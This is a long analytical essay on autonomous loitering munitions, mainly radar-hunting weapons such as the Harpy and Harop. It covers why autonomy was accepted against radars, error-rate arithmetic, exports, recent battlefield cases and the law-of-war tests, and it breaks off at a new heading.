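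Even without jamming, the curve of the Earth can block the radio link between a weapon and its operator. A ground station can reach an aircraft flying at h metres out to a distance of roughly 4.1√h kilometres. A weapon 200 kilometres away must therefore stay above about 2,400 metres to remain in contact, and a Harpy diving from 4,600 metres at that distance would lose contact with its operator about halfway down. Another aircraft could relay the signal, but the attacker would have to pay for that aircraft and protect it.

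Corbett suggests a way to keep the person involved. A drone that finds a target while out of contact flies back towards its operator until the link returns, and then reports the position. This could work against a parked tank. But if the drone has to fly 20 kilometres at 120 kilometres an hour, the report arrives ten minutes late, and a mobile missile battery may have left.

A weapon overhead can also keep radars off the air without hitting any, as the pre-emptive HARM shots did for a few minutes at a time. An autonomous weapon is a stronger threat because the radar crew cannot stop it by jamming a link to its operator.

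The radar crew still has to believe that the weapon will arrive. Atashjameh (2026), in *Suppression of Enemy Air Defense*, studied Iran's attempt to use missiles and cheap drones in place of a modern air force. Iran says its Kian drones can carry receivers that home on radars, and Atashjameh reports that Iran used the drones against Israel in June 2025. Israeli and American forces shot down many of the Iranian drones on the long flight, moved their radars, and used decoys and jamming. The attacks used up interceptors but did not suppress the defences for long. Atashjameh does not count how many drones got close enough to search for a radar, so the episode is weak evidence of how well the seekers work. But it suggests that a cheap weapon cannot suppress air defences if the defenders can shoot it down before it reaches them.

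Low cost matters because an air force can afford to lose a cheap weapon over an area that turns out to contain no radar. Brown reports that a Global Hawk, a large American reconnaissance drone, cost $222 million in 2012, enough to buy about 1,100 Tacit Rainbows at $200,000 each, ignoring inflation. But armed forces also buy cheap one-way drones to attack vehicles and troops, and Boulanin and Verbruggen found that operators controlled the large majority of loitering weapons remotely.

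### Why the mistakes seemed tolerable

A radar must transmit to work, and its signal helps to identify it. Brown concluded that distinction, the legal duty to tell military targets from civilian ones, "should not be a problem" for autonomous aircraft on this mission. The argument depends on how little a person adds to the identification. A pilot who fires a HARM normally does not look at the radar. Equipment on the F-16 detects the signal, identifies the radar type and estimates its position, and the pilot approves the result. Replacing that approval with a fixed rule removes less human judgement than it would in an attack on a car, where an operator with a camera might notice who was getting in.

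Brown goes too far, because the pilot knows things that the seeker does not detect. A pilot may know that friendly troops have moved into a valley, or that a border is close. The strikes on American radars in 1991 and on the house in Sofia were failures of this kind. A well-drawn search area can replace some of the pilot's knowledge, but it reflects only what people knew when they drew it.

A radar that guides missiles is nearly always a military object, whatever its crew is doing. Other targets require more judgement, because a truck may carry soldiers in the morning and refugees in the afternoon, and a soldier may be trying to surrender. Radars with civilian uses are harder to judge, such as an airport radar that also reports to an air defence command post.

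Attacks on radars can kill people, since crews often work in or beside the equipment, and one of the stray HARMs of 1991 killed a Marine. Brookings understates this danger when it describes attacks on weapons without a crew on board as "military hardware destroying military hardware". But the people most at risk are usually soldiers operating a weapon, whom the other side can already lawfully attack.

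Barrie and colleagues quote a rule of thumb that nearly every successful use of AI either has a person in the loop or does very little harm when it fails. Attacks on radars meet the second condition better than attacks on most other targets, because a weapon that hits a harbour radar by mistake may destroy only an unattended antenna, whereas one that hits the wrong bus kills the passengers. An airport radar is an exception, since losing it in bad weather could endanger several airliners at once.

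### Counting the look-alikes

A simple calculation shows how much the number of wrong attacks depends on the surroundings. Suppose each square mile contains, on average, d look-alikes, which are objects that the seeker might mistake for a target. If the weapon searches A square miles and the seeker has a probability p of accepting any one look-alike, the expected number of wrong attacks is d × A × p. The figures below are invented, except for the area, which is what LOCAAS could search.

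| | Hunting launchers among trucks | Hunting radars among other radars |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes per square mile | 2 | 0.02 |
| Area searched | 62 square miles | 62 square miles |
| Look-alikes in the area | 124 | 1.24 |
| Error rate | 1% | 1% |
| Expected wrong attacks | 1.24 | 0.0124 |

The two seekers are equally good, but the one that looks for launchers makes a hundred times as many mistakes. To match the other, it would have to mistake only one truck in 10,000 for a launcher. A weapon with one warhead can attack only once, so the figure of 1.24 attacks has to be converted to a probability. If the weapon searches the whole area without finding a real target, its chance of making a wrong attack is about 71 percent among the trucks and 1.2 percent among the radars.

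This advantage is less certain than it appears in the table. A laser seeker examines only the ground near its flight path, but a radio seeker may detect signals from far away. If it picks up radars within 30 miles, it covers about 2,800 square miles. With 0.02 look-alikes per square mile, that area contains about 57, and the expected number of wrong attacks rises to 0.57. A radar's strong signal makes it easy to find, but strong signals also mean the seeker detects many more radars that it could mistake for its target. Restricting the search area reduces this risk only if the weapon can recognise and ignore signals from outside it.

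The formula also treats each mistake as independent. On that assumption, if a battery launches 54 weapons and each has an expected 0.0124 wrong attacks, the chance that at least one attacks the wrong target is about 49 percent. But all 54 probably carry the same emitter library. If that library wrongly includes the signal of one harbour radar, all of them may attack it, while in another area none would make a mistake.

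The seeker's error rate also depends on the conditions it works in. Clutter and bad weather both raise it, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen, though weather affects a radio receiver less than a camera or laser. In the Modern War Institute collection, Jules Hurst warns that even extensive testing cannot predict, for every situation, the error rate of a naval mine that has to tell warships from other vessels. Hurst was writing about machine learning, which the Harpy does not use, but the warning also applies to a fixed library of radar signals. Radars in a war may not transmit as they did when intelligence staff recorded them, and the enemy may set out decoys that copy their signals.

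The formula also ignores how much harm a mistake does, which matters to a commander. It counts an attack on an empty harbour mast the same as an attack on a full bus. It also leaves out attacks on friendly radars whose type the seeker has correctly recognised. Having few look-alikes therefore reduces the risk of autonomy, but does not by itself make it safe.

### One aircraft with two modes

It is hard to separate how useful autonomy was from how acceptable it was by comparing weapons with different seekers, ranges and data links. Some later Israeli weapons allow a better comparison because each had both modes. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that the Harop, the Harpy NG and the smaller Orbiter 1K could attack either autonomously or with a human in the loop. The autonomous mode appeared to be reserved for air defences. Against valuable targets such as armoured vehicles, an operator watched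 through a camera and could call off the attack until a few seconds before impact.

The weapon has the same airframe and radio link in both modes, so neither cost nor the lack of a link can explain the difference in whether a person must approve the attack. The type of target can, though the comparison is imperfect because the weapon uses a radio seeker against a radar and a camera against a vehicle, and the camera's pictures may be harder to interpret automatically. The evidence also comes mainly from trade publications rather than from the orders that armed forces gave their crews. Still, this comparison is the clearest sign that people were more willing to do without approval when the target was a radar.

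### Submarines, ships and incoming missiles

If this explanation is right, autonomy should also have come early in other missions where people struggle to choose each target and few nearby objects could be mistaken for one.

| Target | Why choosing each one is difficult | Look-alikes nearby | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | They hide, and radio carries badly under water | Very few in deep water | CAPTOR mine, 1979 |
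| Ships | They move while the missile is flying | Few in open ocean, many on trade routes | Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, early 1980s |
| Incoming missiles | They may arrive within seconds | Few, but friendly aircraft may be among them | Aegis, 1983 |
| Radars | They move and switch off, and links fail | Few in many areas | Harpy, late 1980s |
| Armoured vehicles | They move and hide | Many | Brimstone, which searches only briefly |

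The dates fit this explanation quite well. Weapons that choose their own targets appeared first at sea, and the Harpy was among the first offensive ones on land. Vehicles are the most informative comparison because they move, hide and operate under missile defences just as radars do, so autonomy would be about as useful against them. But vehicles are surrounded by many similar objects, and the weapons that armed forces accepted against them search only briefly or over a small area.

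Autonomous missile defence became acceptable for a somewhat different reason. An operator who hesitates may die, and the target is already attacking. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, Robert Work, when he was US deputy defence secretary, thought autonomy perfectly justified in defence but much more problematic in offensive operations. That distinction explains Aegis but not the Harpy, which goes looking for its targets. The number of objects that could be mistaken for the target explains the Harpy better, though five examples cannot establish a rule, and CAPTOR and Aegis differ from the Harpy in many other ways.

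Brown accepts modern homing torpedoes because a crew decides to launch them. By that standard the Harpy is acceptable too, since a person launches it. But under the US Department of Defense's definition it is autonomous, because after launch it selects and attacks a radar that nobody has chosen. Some of the argument about whether radar-hunting weapons crossed a new line is about whether the decision that matters is the launch or the choice of target.

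### Rival explanations

Three countries with different wars in mind all thought that a radar was a suitable target for a weapon with no operator. The United States began the Axillary project in 1973, before Israel began the Harpy, and West Germany wanted a similar drone. Israel's own history therefore does not explain the choice of target well, but it does explain why Israel persisted. Israel had suffered badly from SAMs in 1973 and defeated them in 1982, and it expected to meet them again.

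A second possible reason is that engineers could adapt existing technology. Anti-radiation missiles had carried working seekers since the 1960s, and Boulanin and Verbruggen observe that loitering weapons in their autonomous mode operate very much like those missiles. A company could make a radar-hunting loitering munition by adapting such a seeker and putting it in a slower aircraft, whereas LOCAAS needed a new laser seeker and software that could recognise shapes. This must account for part of the timing. But adapting a seeker could be difficult, and Dornier failed to make one that covered enough radars. Heat-seeking missiles were also common by the 1960s, yet nobody seems to have fielded a loitering weapon that dived on any source of heat. A seeker has to tell targets from other things before anyone will let it operate unsupervised, and radio signals made that comparatively easy. The existing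 seeker and the recognisable target are therefore largely the same explanation.

Exports can help to explain why the Harpy lasted, but not the original choice, because customers can buy only a weapon that somebody has decided to develop. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that Israel sold the Harpy and similar designs to many countries, and that the cancellation of German, British and American competitors left Israel dominant in the market. Foreign orders let a small country spread its costs, which gives it a reason to keep a production line open that a single large customer may not have.

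The most serious rival explanation is that nobody was questioning autonomous weapons at the time. The United States had no policy on them until 2012, and international talks began in 2014. The American officials who rejected the Harpy in 1989 apparently did not object that it chose its own target. They may have thought radars were acceptable targets, but it is equally possible that they had not considered the matter.

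There was some scrutiny before 2012, though. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, controversy over autonomous targeting helped to end LOCAAS and several other loitering weapons. More importantly, weak scrutiny would have helped every autonomous weapon, so it cannot explain why radars were treated differently from vehicles. The two modes of the Israeli aircraft still show that difference in 2017, well after the public debate had begun. Weak scrutiny probably made the Harpy's introduction quieter, but Israel has not published its own discussions from the 1980s, which makes it harder to say how much it mattered.

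### Brown's four futures

*Bolts from Orion*, which Air University Press accepted in 2016 and published in 2019, argues for more autonomy in this mission but against full autonomy. Brown, a logistics specialist, imagined four futures and compared their technical difficulty, their financial risk, and the resistance they would probably meet from the Air Force and politicians.

In the most ambitious future, people give the order to begin, and an uncrewed aircraft at 60,000 feet then studies the enemy's air defences, predicts where the batteries will be and directs other drones to attack them, all on its own. In another, five large aircraft release 500 small drones, which in turn release 5,000 tiny ones to find and jam the radars. In a third, the pilot of an F-35 fighter directs four uncrewed aircraft that fly ahead, search and carry the weapons. In the fourth, there are no new drones, and pilots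 in F-16s and F-35s continue to take the risk.

Brown preferred pairing a pilot with four uncrewed aircraft. Software would fly the aircraft, while the pilot would confirm targets and decide when the aircraft could switch to attacking on their own. Brown thought swarms were promising but further off, and judged full autonomy too great a "technological and political risk". Money for full autonomy would have to come from crewed aircraft, and if the technology failed, the United States would have neither.

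Brown worried less about hitting the wrong radar than about whether software could plan and fly the whole mission, and whether the Air Force and the public would accept it. Brown thought the duty to distinguish military from civilian targets was manageable, and proposed to deal with proportionality, the duty not to cause excessive civilian harm, by confining autonomous attacks to areas where such harm was unlikely. The commander who sent the aircraft would be responsible for its mistakes. Brown's objections therefore do not contradict the reasons for accepting the Harpy. Brown was rejecting a much more capable machine that would return to base, choose among many kinds of target and decide when to fire.

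The technical half of that judgement is more dated than the political half, since the question of who authorises an attack remains. Brown relied on forecasts that computers powerful enough to simulate a human brain might arrive by 2020, and on an expert who thought human-level AI was impossible with existing kinds of computer. Neither helps much in judging the software of 2026.

### Air-power thinking in 2025 and 2026

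Recent writers mostly agree with Brown about the problem. CSIS's *The Evolution of Airpower* finds that neither Russia nor Ukraine has shown it can disable the other's integrated air defences. Dahm (2025) warns in *Disconnected by Design* that the US Air Force's plans assume that communications will work, though China intends to disrupt them.

Slides for Dahm's Mitchell Institute report (2025) propose using advanced fighters to move decisions forward to the aircraft nearest the enemy, instead of letting the weapon choose the target. A pilot close to the fight can decide without a link to headquarters, so a broken link would not require the weapon to choose. However, this puts the pilot back within reach of the missiles.

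Sdrakas, an officer at NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, wants the alliance to combine anti-radiation missiles with cyberattacks, jamming drones and affordable swarms. Sdrakas does not discuss whether any of these should select targets by themselves. In the article's example from Ukraine, small drones find Russian radars and launchers, and artillery, missiles or one-way drones then hit them. The Ukrainians have destroyed parts of S-400 batteries this way, but lasting suppression has been harder because the Russian defences move and jammers protect them.

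Brown's preferred future is now the usual one in writing about uncrewed wingmen, drones that accompany a crewed fighter. Moscioni (2025) takes this position in the title of *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen*. TRENDS Research, a think tank in the United Arab Emirates, lists helping with SEAD among the wingmen's tasks and leaves the larger decisions to people. At a US Air Force panel covered in Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes collaborative combat aircraft from concept to combat readiness*, one speaker said that American policy requires humans to remain in control of lethal decisions. That overstates the policy, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but not human approval of every attack.

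*Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, argues that the software directing a force can itself select and engage targets, and will soon do so "without a human operator in the loop". This is closer to the future that Brown rejected. The paper would therefore include that software in the definition of an autonomous weapon. The reasons that made the Harpy acceptable would apply to little of what such software could do. A program that directs many weapons against many kinds of target would have to tell trucks from launchers as well as one radar from another, and a mistake in it could affect the whole force.

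## 2005 to 2026: operators return and autonomy spreads to other targets

Israel sold Harpys to China in 1994, and a decade later the sale caused a serious dispute with the United States. The Americans objected to China owning the weapon and to where China might use it, not to the fact that it chose its own targets.

### China's Harpys

The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that follows weapons policy, put China's Harpy fleet at up to 100, which would be nearly two full batteries. Chile, India, South Korea and Turkey also bought the Harpy.

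According to an Israeli newspaper report relayed by the military news site DefenceTalk, Israel told Washington about the original sale, the Americans disliked it but did not object firmly, and Israeli officials took this as permission. Israel supplied spare parts in 2002 and, according to Flight International, agreed in 2003 to upgrade the weapons. China asked for seven more kits in 2004, but Amos Yaron, the senior official in Israel's defence ministry, stopped the delivery because of American sensitivity.

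That year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, warned that the Harpys threatened command centres on Taiwan and American forces in the region. American officials particularly feared that the upgrade would add sensors that could find a radar even when it was switched off, which would have weakened radar crews' main defence.

Washington imposed sanctions on Israel's defence industry. SpaceWar's *Israel, US Resolve Row Over China Arms Deal* (2005), an AFP news agency report, mentions concern that Israeli equipment contained American technology that China could use against Taiwan. The Harpy had no American subsystems, but the United States had other leverage because it gave Israel billions of dollars in aid and supplied technology for many other Israeli weapons. It had also suspended cooperation with Israel on a new fighter, the Joint Strike Fighter.

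By May 2005 Israel had agreed not to carry out the upgrade, according to Globes' *Harpy UAV compromise with US* (2005). The two governments announced a wider understanding on 16 August. The United Nations' *U.S., Israel Agree To Consult on Future Israeli Weapons Sales* quotes a Pentagon spokesman as saying that the United States would have no veto over Israeli arms sales. The United States probably did not need a formal veto, because Israel had by then given up two Chinese contracts under American pressure. The other contract was for radar aircraft, and cancelling it cost Israel $350 million in compensation.

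### A camera for silent radars

IAI was already planning a weapon that could attack a silent radar. In 2005 Flight International described an improved Harpy with a data link and a seeker that combined a radio receiver with a camera. A "squadron" of them would circle over an area and receive reports of possible targets, and people on the ground or in a crewed aircraft would tell them which to attack first. The Harop, which IAI showed publicly in 2009, has both the data link and the camera.

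A Harop operator watches the camera feed, picks out an object and orders the attack. Boulanin and Verbruggen explain that an operator who calls off an attack can send the weapon back to circling, order it to destroy itself or, in some cases, bring it back to base. The weapon is semi-autonomous when used this way. A radar crew can no longer rely on switching off the radar, because the operator can still see the antenna through the camera. The crew also has to hide the antenna or drive it away.

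However, a camera searches much more slowly than a radio receiver. A radio seeker that detects any transmitting radar within 30 kilometres covers about 2,800 square kilometres at once. A camera surveying a strip one kilometre wide from an aircraft flying at 185 kilometres an hour would need about 15 hours to search the same area. The operator therefore needs some idea of where to look, which can come from another drone or, if the radar's crew transmitted briefly before switching off, from the weapon's own receiver.

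The Harop's camera also lets its operator attack targets that have no radar, such as a bus, which a Harpy cannot home on. Requiring human approval prevents attacks that nobody has ordered, but the camera that came with it greatly enlarged the target class. The remaining limits were mostly the operator's orders and judgement.

### Four weapons in 2017

In a 2017 survey for SIPRI, Boulanin and Verbruggen found only four operational loitering weapons, all Israeli, that could find, track and attack targets without human help after launch. The Harpy always worked this way, while the Harop, the Harpy NG and the Orbiter 1K seemed to do so only against air defences.

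The survey left out weapons that could loiter for no more than 30 minutes, which excluded some of the small weapons that a soldier can carry in a backpack, such as the American Switchblade. Armed forces had started to buy small and medium-sized loitering weapons after the American interventions in Iraq and Afghanistan, mainly to support troops against insurgents. These weapons needed autonomy less than the Harpy did, because an operator nearby could usually stay in radio contact. They also needed more human judgement, because their targets were often people with other people around them.

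The count of four is better supported than the claim about air defences. The Orbiter 1K fits that claim poorly because its manufacturer advertises a camera, not a radar-homing seeker. Scharre and Horowitz had counted only one such weapon two years earlier, but the number did not necessarily quadruple. The Harop was already in service when they made their count, and they may have classed it as human-operated.

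### Newer radar hunters in Israel, Taiwan and China

In 2019 IAI introduced the Mini Harpy, a weapon that weighs about 45 kilograms and can fly for about two hours. It carries a radio seeker and a camera. It can attack a transmitting radar autonomously, but an operator has to approve an attack on anything else.

Under this rule, the Mini Harpy may attack a radar without human approval while the radar is transmitting, but a person has to approve the attack once the crew switch it off. The radar is just as military when it is off, and an attack would endanger the same people, so the only difference is how the weapon can recognise it. The rule is therefore evidence that designers accepted autonomy against transmitting radars because a signal identifies its source, and it is better evidence than a comparison between radars and vehicles. Designers may also have had no choice, if software in 2019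 could not reliably recognise a radar in a camera picture, but that explanation is also about how the weapon can recognise its target.

Taiwan developed its own radar-hunting drone, the Chien Hsiang, and showed it publicly in 2017. It closely resembles the Harpy, and trucks carry both in launch boxes. The Taiwan Strait is about 180 kilometres wide on average, so a weapon flying at the Harpy's top speed would take about an hour to cross it. It would then search a coast with many military radars, but also with ports, airports and some of the world's busiest shipping lanes. Its emitter library would have to be unusually good to tell the military radars from the civilian ones, some of which would be on ships that were not in the area when the operators drew up the plan.

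China displayed a similar weapon, the ASN-301, at an arms fair in Abu Dhabi the same year. Many observers consider it a copy of the Harpy because the two look so alike, and China had owned Harpys for more than 20 years by then. The manufacturer has not explained where the design came from. The American intervention of 2005 may have delayed a better Chinese weapon, but it did not stop China from making one of this kind. Neither the ASN-301 nor the Chien Hsiang is among SIPRI's four, perhaps because they were not yet in service or because their makers had published so little.

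### Which mode did they use in combat?

The Harop's first well-reported use in war had little to do with radars. In April 2016 Azerbaijan used it against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh, a disputed region in the South Caucasus. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the weapons hit six military targets, including a bus full of volunteers, artillery, air defence systems and a runway. Operators reportedly chose the targets, and they must have chosen the bus and the runway if the autonomous mode only works against radars.

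Azerbaijan used Harops again in the much larger war of autumn 2020. It also flew old, uncrewed An-2 biplanes, apparently so that Armenian air defences would fire at them and reveal their positions, as Syrian batteries had done in 1982. Armed drones and loitering munitions then attacked the batteries. Azerbaijan published many videos from these weapons' cameras, which suggests that operators were watching and choosing targets. But a ministry advertising its success will publish the attacks that make good pictures, so any attacks in which Harops homed on radar signals without an operator would be less likely to appear.

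India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025. On 8 May the Indian government said that its forces had attacked air defence radars and systems at several places in Pakistan and had put one at Lahore out of action. Pakistan said it had shot down 25 Harops, and reported one civilian killed and four soldiers wounded. India owns both Harpys and Harops. Neither government said whether operators had approved the attacks, and this is hard to infer from the targets because a transmitting radar is the only thing a Harop can attack in either mode. Lahore has a large civilian airport, so a careful commander had good reason to want an operator watching.

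More recent wars have added little to this record. In Israel's attacks on Iranian air defences in June 2025, and in Ukraine's hunt for Russian radars, people could watch and choose the targets, though there is no full public account of which weapons selected their own. After more than 35 years, there seems to be no publicly documented case in which a Harpy or a related weapon chose a radar by itself and destroyed it in combat. Such attacks may well have happened, but a destroyed radar does not show whether an operator approved the dive, and the armed forces that know have little reason to disclose it.

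### Following a target and choosing one

Reports from Ukraine often call a drone autonomous because software steers it during the last part of its flight. Usually, an operator sees a vehicle on a screen and marks it, then the software tracks the vehicle from one image to the next and steers the drone into it, which is called terminal guidance. If jamming cuts the radio link 400 metres from the target, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs the software for only about 14 seconds. Even if the software uses modern image recognition, the drone is semi-autonomous because a person chose the vehicle.

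If the drone instead searches for vehicles and attacks one that no person has marked, the software has selected the target. The two kinds of drone may have the same camera and computer, and may look the same to the people they attack. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that until recently Russia and Ukraine had used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to targets an operator had already chosen.

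This distinction also weakens an earlier claim that an autonomous weapon hunted people for the first time in Libya in 2020. Many newspapers drew that claim from a 2021 report by a UN panel of experts, which said that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones were among the weapons that had pursued retreating fighters there, and that such drones could attack without a data link. The panel did not show that any particular drone had picked its own target, and the manufacturer said that an operator had to choose the target.

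A drone can also act as a scout, marking possible targets on a map and leaving the attack to somebody else. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) describes swarms of drones, programmed by Australian, American and British soldiers, that pick out targets by themselves in English woodland, but it describes no strikes.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

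On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators concluded that people had sent it to the station, where its software was to choose the final target by looking for objects such as propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called it the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

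Several findings support different parts of this account. The drone was one of about six that flew without transmitting any radio signals, and the investigators found cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. This is good evidence that nobody was steering the drones, but it does not show that they chose their targets, since a missile that flies to fixed coordinates needs no operator either.

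The drones contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer from the American company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. This does not prove that they chose their own targets. The drones stored pictures of the terrain to stay on course, and the computer may only have compared these with the view from the camera. Ukraine's military intelligence found the same model of computer in a new Russian cruise missile in August. That missile could therefore process images, but it did not necessarily choose its own target.

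The best evidence is the drones' software, which the Russians had not encrypted. Ukrainian experts said the code listed the types of object the drones had learned to recognise and attack. Reporters from The New York Times saw and photographed the computers from two drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. But the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and the interpretation of the code comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. Russia was probably testing drones that could choose a target near the end of the flight, but it is less certain what this particular drone had selected before it crashed.

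Headlines called the drone fully autonomous, but the evidence does not establish that. If people chose one petrol station and the software chose only a fuel tank within it, the attack resembles one with the CBU-105, whose submunitions pick individual vehicles in a column that a person has chosen. A station measuring 100 by 50 metres would be less than a tenth of the area a CBU-105 covers. Under the American definition, the tanks at one station could count as a specific target group, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. It would no longer fit that category if it could attack a tank anywhere along its route, or look for another station when it did not find the first. The published accounts do not show which was the case.

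A wrong choice of target also does not seem to have caused the deaths. The Insider says the drone failed to get round a building near the station. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), from a Norwegian news agency, says it hit a wall and the debris killed the three. The software may have recognised the tanks correctly but steered badly. An operator with a live picture might have avoided the wall or called off the attack, but whoever planned it had already decided to send explosives to a petrol station in a city.

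These were the first documented civilian deaths, but soldiers may have died earlier. In June 2026, Toggweiler reported in *Ukraine*, an article for the Swiss news site Watson, that a Ukrainian unit had used autonomous drones two years before to kill Russian soldiers and destroy a truck, in what it called a "test". If the drones picked out the soldiers themselves, software was selecting people in combat by about 2024. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, told The New York Times in July 2026 that Ukraine had also been testing drones that select their own targets in Crimea. Meduza knew of no deaths from those tests.

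### A vehicle in the Swedish snow

A Swedish test gives clearer evidence of target selection because the engineers controlled the conditions and described them. It took place in January 2026, although most of the coverage came in September. A small BAE Systems drone called ALMA flew over a test range using software from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechRadar article, reports that the drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive charge.

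No person marked the vehicle, so this was target selection and not just terminal guidance. People still defined the mission and pressed a button to start it. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that they also drew the map the drone relied on. A pilot stood by with a continuous radio connection but did not intervene. This human-on-the-loop arrangement allowed more supervision than the early Harpys did.

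The map did the same job as the Harpy's search area, but the ranking was a bigger change. A Harpy may also have to choose between several radars, though all are in one target class and on one list of signals. The Swedish drone compared different objects by appearance and estimated which was worth most. Somebody had to decide in advance what makes one vehicle more valuable than another, and an error in that judgement could send the drone to the wrong object even if it had identified everything correctly.

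One successful strike is weak evidence of how often the drone would choose wrongly. To show with 95 percent confidence that it does so less than once in 100 attempts, the engineers would need about 299 correct choices in a row, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. Those attempts would also have to include decoys, burnt-out wrecks, civilian lorries and poor weather, because a dark vehicle on open snow is close to the easiest case. InternetUA notes that BAE's press release about the event, a three-day demonstration for some 20 companies, did not mention the strike.

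### Drones that attack drones

Small interceptors, which fly into other drones, may be the next weapons to choose their own targets routinely. InternetUA's *У Швеції створили дрон-перехоплювач, який здатен самостійно виявляти та знищувати цілі* (2026) describes the K100XR, made by the Swedish company Nordic Air Defence. It is 30 centimetres long and flies at more than 350 kilometres an hour. The company says the K100XR's software can detect, follow and destroy a drone with no outside control, and that the interceptor has flown in combat conditions. In a public demonstration it found and attacked target drones.

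Much of the case for autonomy against radars also applies to drones. The target has no crew, it may be only seconds away, and jamming can cut the link to an operator. The search is also so short that the commander's knowledge of who is nearby has almost no time to go out of date. The K100XR can reach drones up to three kilometres away, and at top speed it covers that distance in about 31 seconds. The obvious look-alikes are birds and friendly drones, and attacking either by mistake would usually destroy only the interceptor and whatever it hit, but attacking a small crewed aircraft would be much worse.

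The manufacturer's description does not make clear whether the software selects the target, and the same interceptor could work either way depending on how soldiers use it. If a soldier sees one drone approaching and launches an interceptor at it, the soldier has chosen the target and the software only has to find it again. If the soldier launches towards a swarm, or leaves the system to react to whatever arrives, the software chooses the target.

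### Do radars still come first?

Radar hunting is still the most established offensive use of autonomous target selection. Israel, China and Taiwan have all developed weapons for it, several other countries have bought them, and armed forces have had more than three decades to get used to it. For other targets on land, comparable evidence comes mainly from Brimstone, whose search is short, and from tests and small trials whose results are hard to check.

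New development no longer focuses mainly on radars. The best-documented attempts in 2026 to let software choose a target involved an armoured vehicle, propane tanks and other drones. All of them used cameras or similar sensors, which can recognise objects whether or not they transmit. The equipment has also become much easier to obtain, since Russia apparently fitted its drones with a civilian computer that anyone can buy from a reseller.

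Jamming in Ukraine has given both sides a strong reason to use weapons that work without an operator, as the danger to aircrews did over North Vietnam. But trucks, fuel tanks and people are still as hard to tell apart from the harmless things around them.

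## 2012 to 2026: rules that limit autonomous weapons by type of target

The law of war applied to the Harpy long before anyone wrote rules for autonomous weapons. Since 2012, governments, lawyers and campaigners have proposed further rules, several of which would let a weapon choose its own targets only if those targets belong to certain types. The permitted types usually include military radars, but whether an attack is lawful depends on more than the type of target.

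### Three legal tests

Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the main rules on attacks. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but the ICRC considers these rules customary law, which binds every state.

An attack must pass three tests. The rule of *distinction* allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The rule of *proportionality* forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on *precautions* requires attackers to do everything feasible to check the target, to choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and to call off an attack that turns out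 to be unlawful.

Some objects are easier to classify in advance as military objectives than others. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes military radars, tanks and warships as military objectives *by nature*. A civilian vehicle is a military objective *by use* only while it carries soldiers to the front, so its status could change several times during a weapon's seven-hour flight.

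Even a radar can stop being a lawful target, because destroying it must still bring a military advantage. If a ceasefire starts in the third hour of a Harpy's flight, destroying the radar may no longer bring one, and nobody can recall a Harpy that has no radio link.

### A radar beside a hospital

Suppose a commander launches a Harpy over an area where an enemy missile battery is hiding. Three hours later, the battery's crew park beside a hospital and switch on their tracking radar. The signal matches an entry in the Harpy's emitter library, and the weapon dives at the radar.

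An attack on a radar at a hospital passes the test of distinction, since the radar is a military objective wherever it stands. The radar's crew may have broken the law by using the hospital as a shield, but the attacker still has to take the patients into account.

The seeker cannot weigh the likely harm of an attack against its military advantage. It measures only the radar's signal, which would be the same in an empty field. The likely harm depends on who is near the radar and on indirect effects, such as the loss of the hospital's generator. The seeker can also tell little about the military advantage from the signal. Destroying a radar that covers the route of a raid due in ten minutes helps the attacker more than destroying it after the raid. A more precise emitter library would not help, because the weapon has already identified the radar correctly.

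So people have to weigh the harm before the launch. The ICRC argues that they must consider every strike the weapon might make, throughout the search area and the whole flight, and allow for changes that they can reasonably foresee. Each possible strike has to be lawful, so a commander can't rely on the average harm. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the radar will be beside the hospital when the weapon attacks, that a strike there would kill 20 patients, and that a strike anywhere else would kill none. If those 20 deaths would be excessive and the commander could foresee them, the launch is unlawful on the ICRC's reading, even though the weapon will probably find the radar somewhere else. This is so even if the average of one death per launch might seem proportionate because the radar threatens a large raid.

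The ICRC is more flexible about the military advantage. In its paper's example, an army launches autonomous loitering munitions at radars as part of a larger attack on an air defence system, and may judge the advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack. This matters for SEAD because destroying one radar may open a route for many aircraft, but judging the advantage this way does not reduce the harm to the patients.

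The commander could exclude hospitals and schools from the search area. If an area of 500 square kilometres contains 24 of them, excluding everything within 500 metres of each removes at most 19 square kilometres, or less than 4 percent. However, the weapon would have to locate a radar before attacking it, to check that it is outside the excluded circles. From 4,600 metres away, an error of one degree in the signal's direction puts the radar about 80 metres from its true position, so the circles would have to be larger to allow for this. The map will also leave out newly opened clinics. If the enemy learns where the circles are, radar crews have a reason to park inside them.

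The ICRC argues that precautions may require an attacker to use a weapon that lets an operator intervene, if that is feasible. An operator watching through a Harop's camera, for example, might notice the hospital and call off the attack. Feasibility depends partly on military circumstances, so a commander whose radio links are jammed would have a better case for using a Harpy than one whose only reason was having more Harpys in stock.

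### When does anyone check the target?

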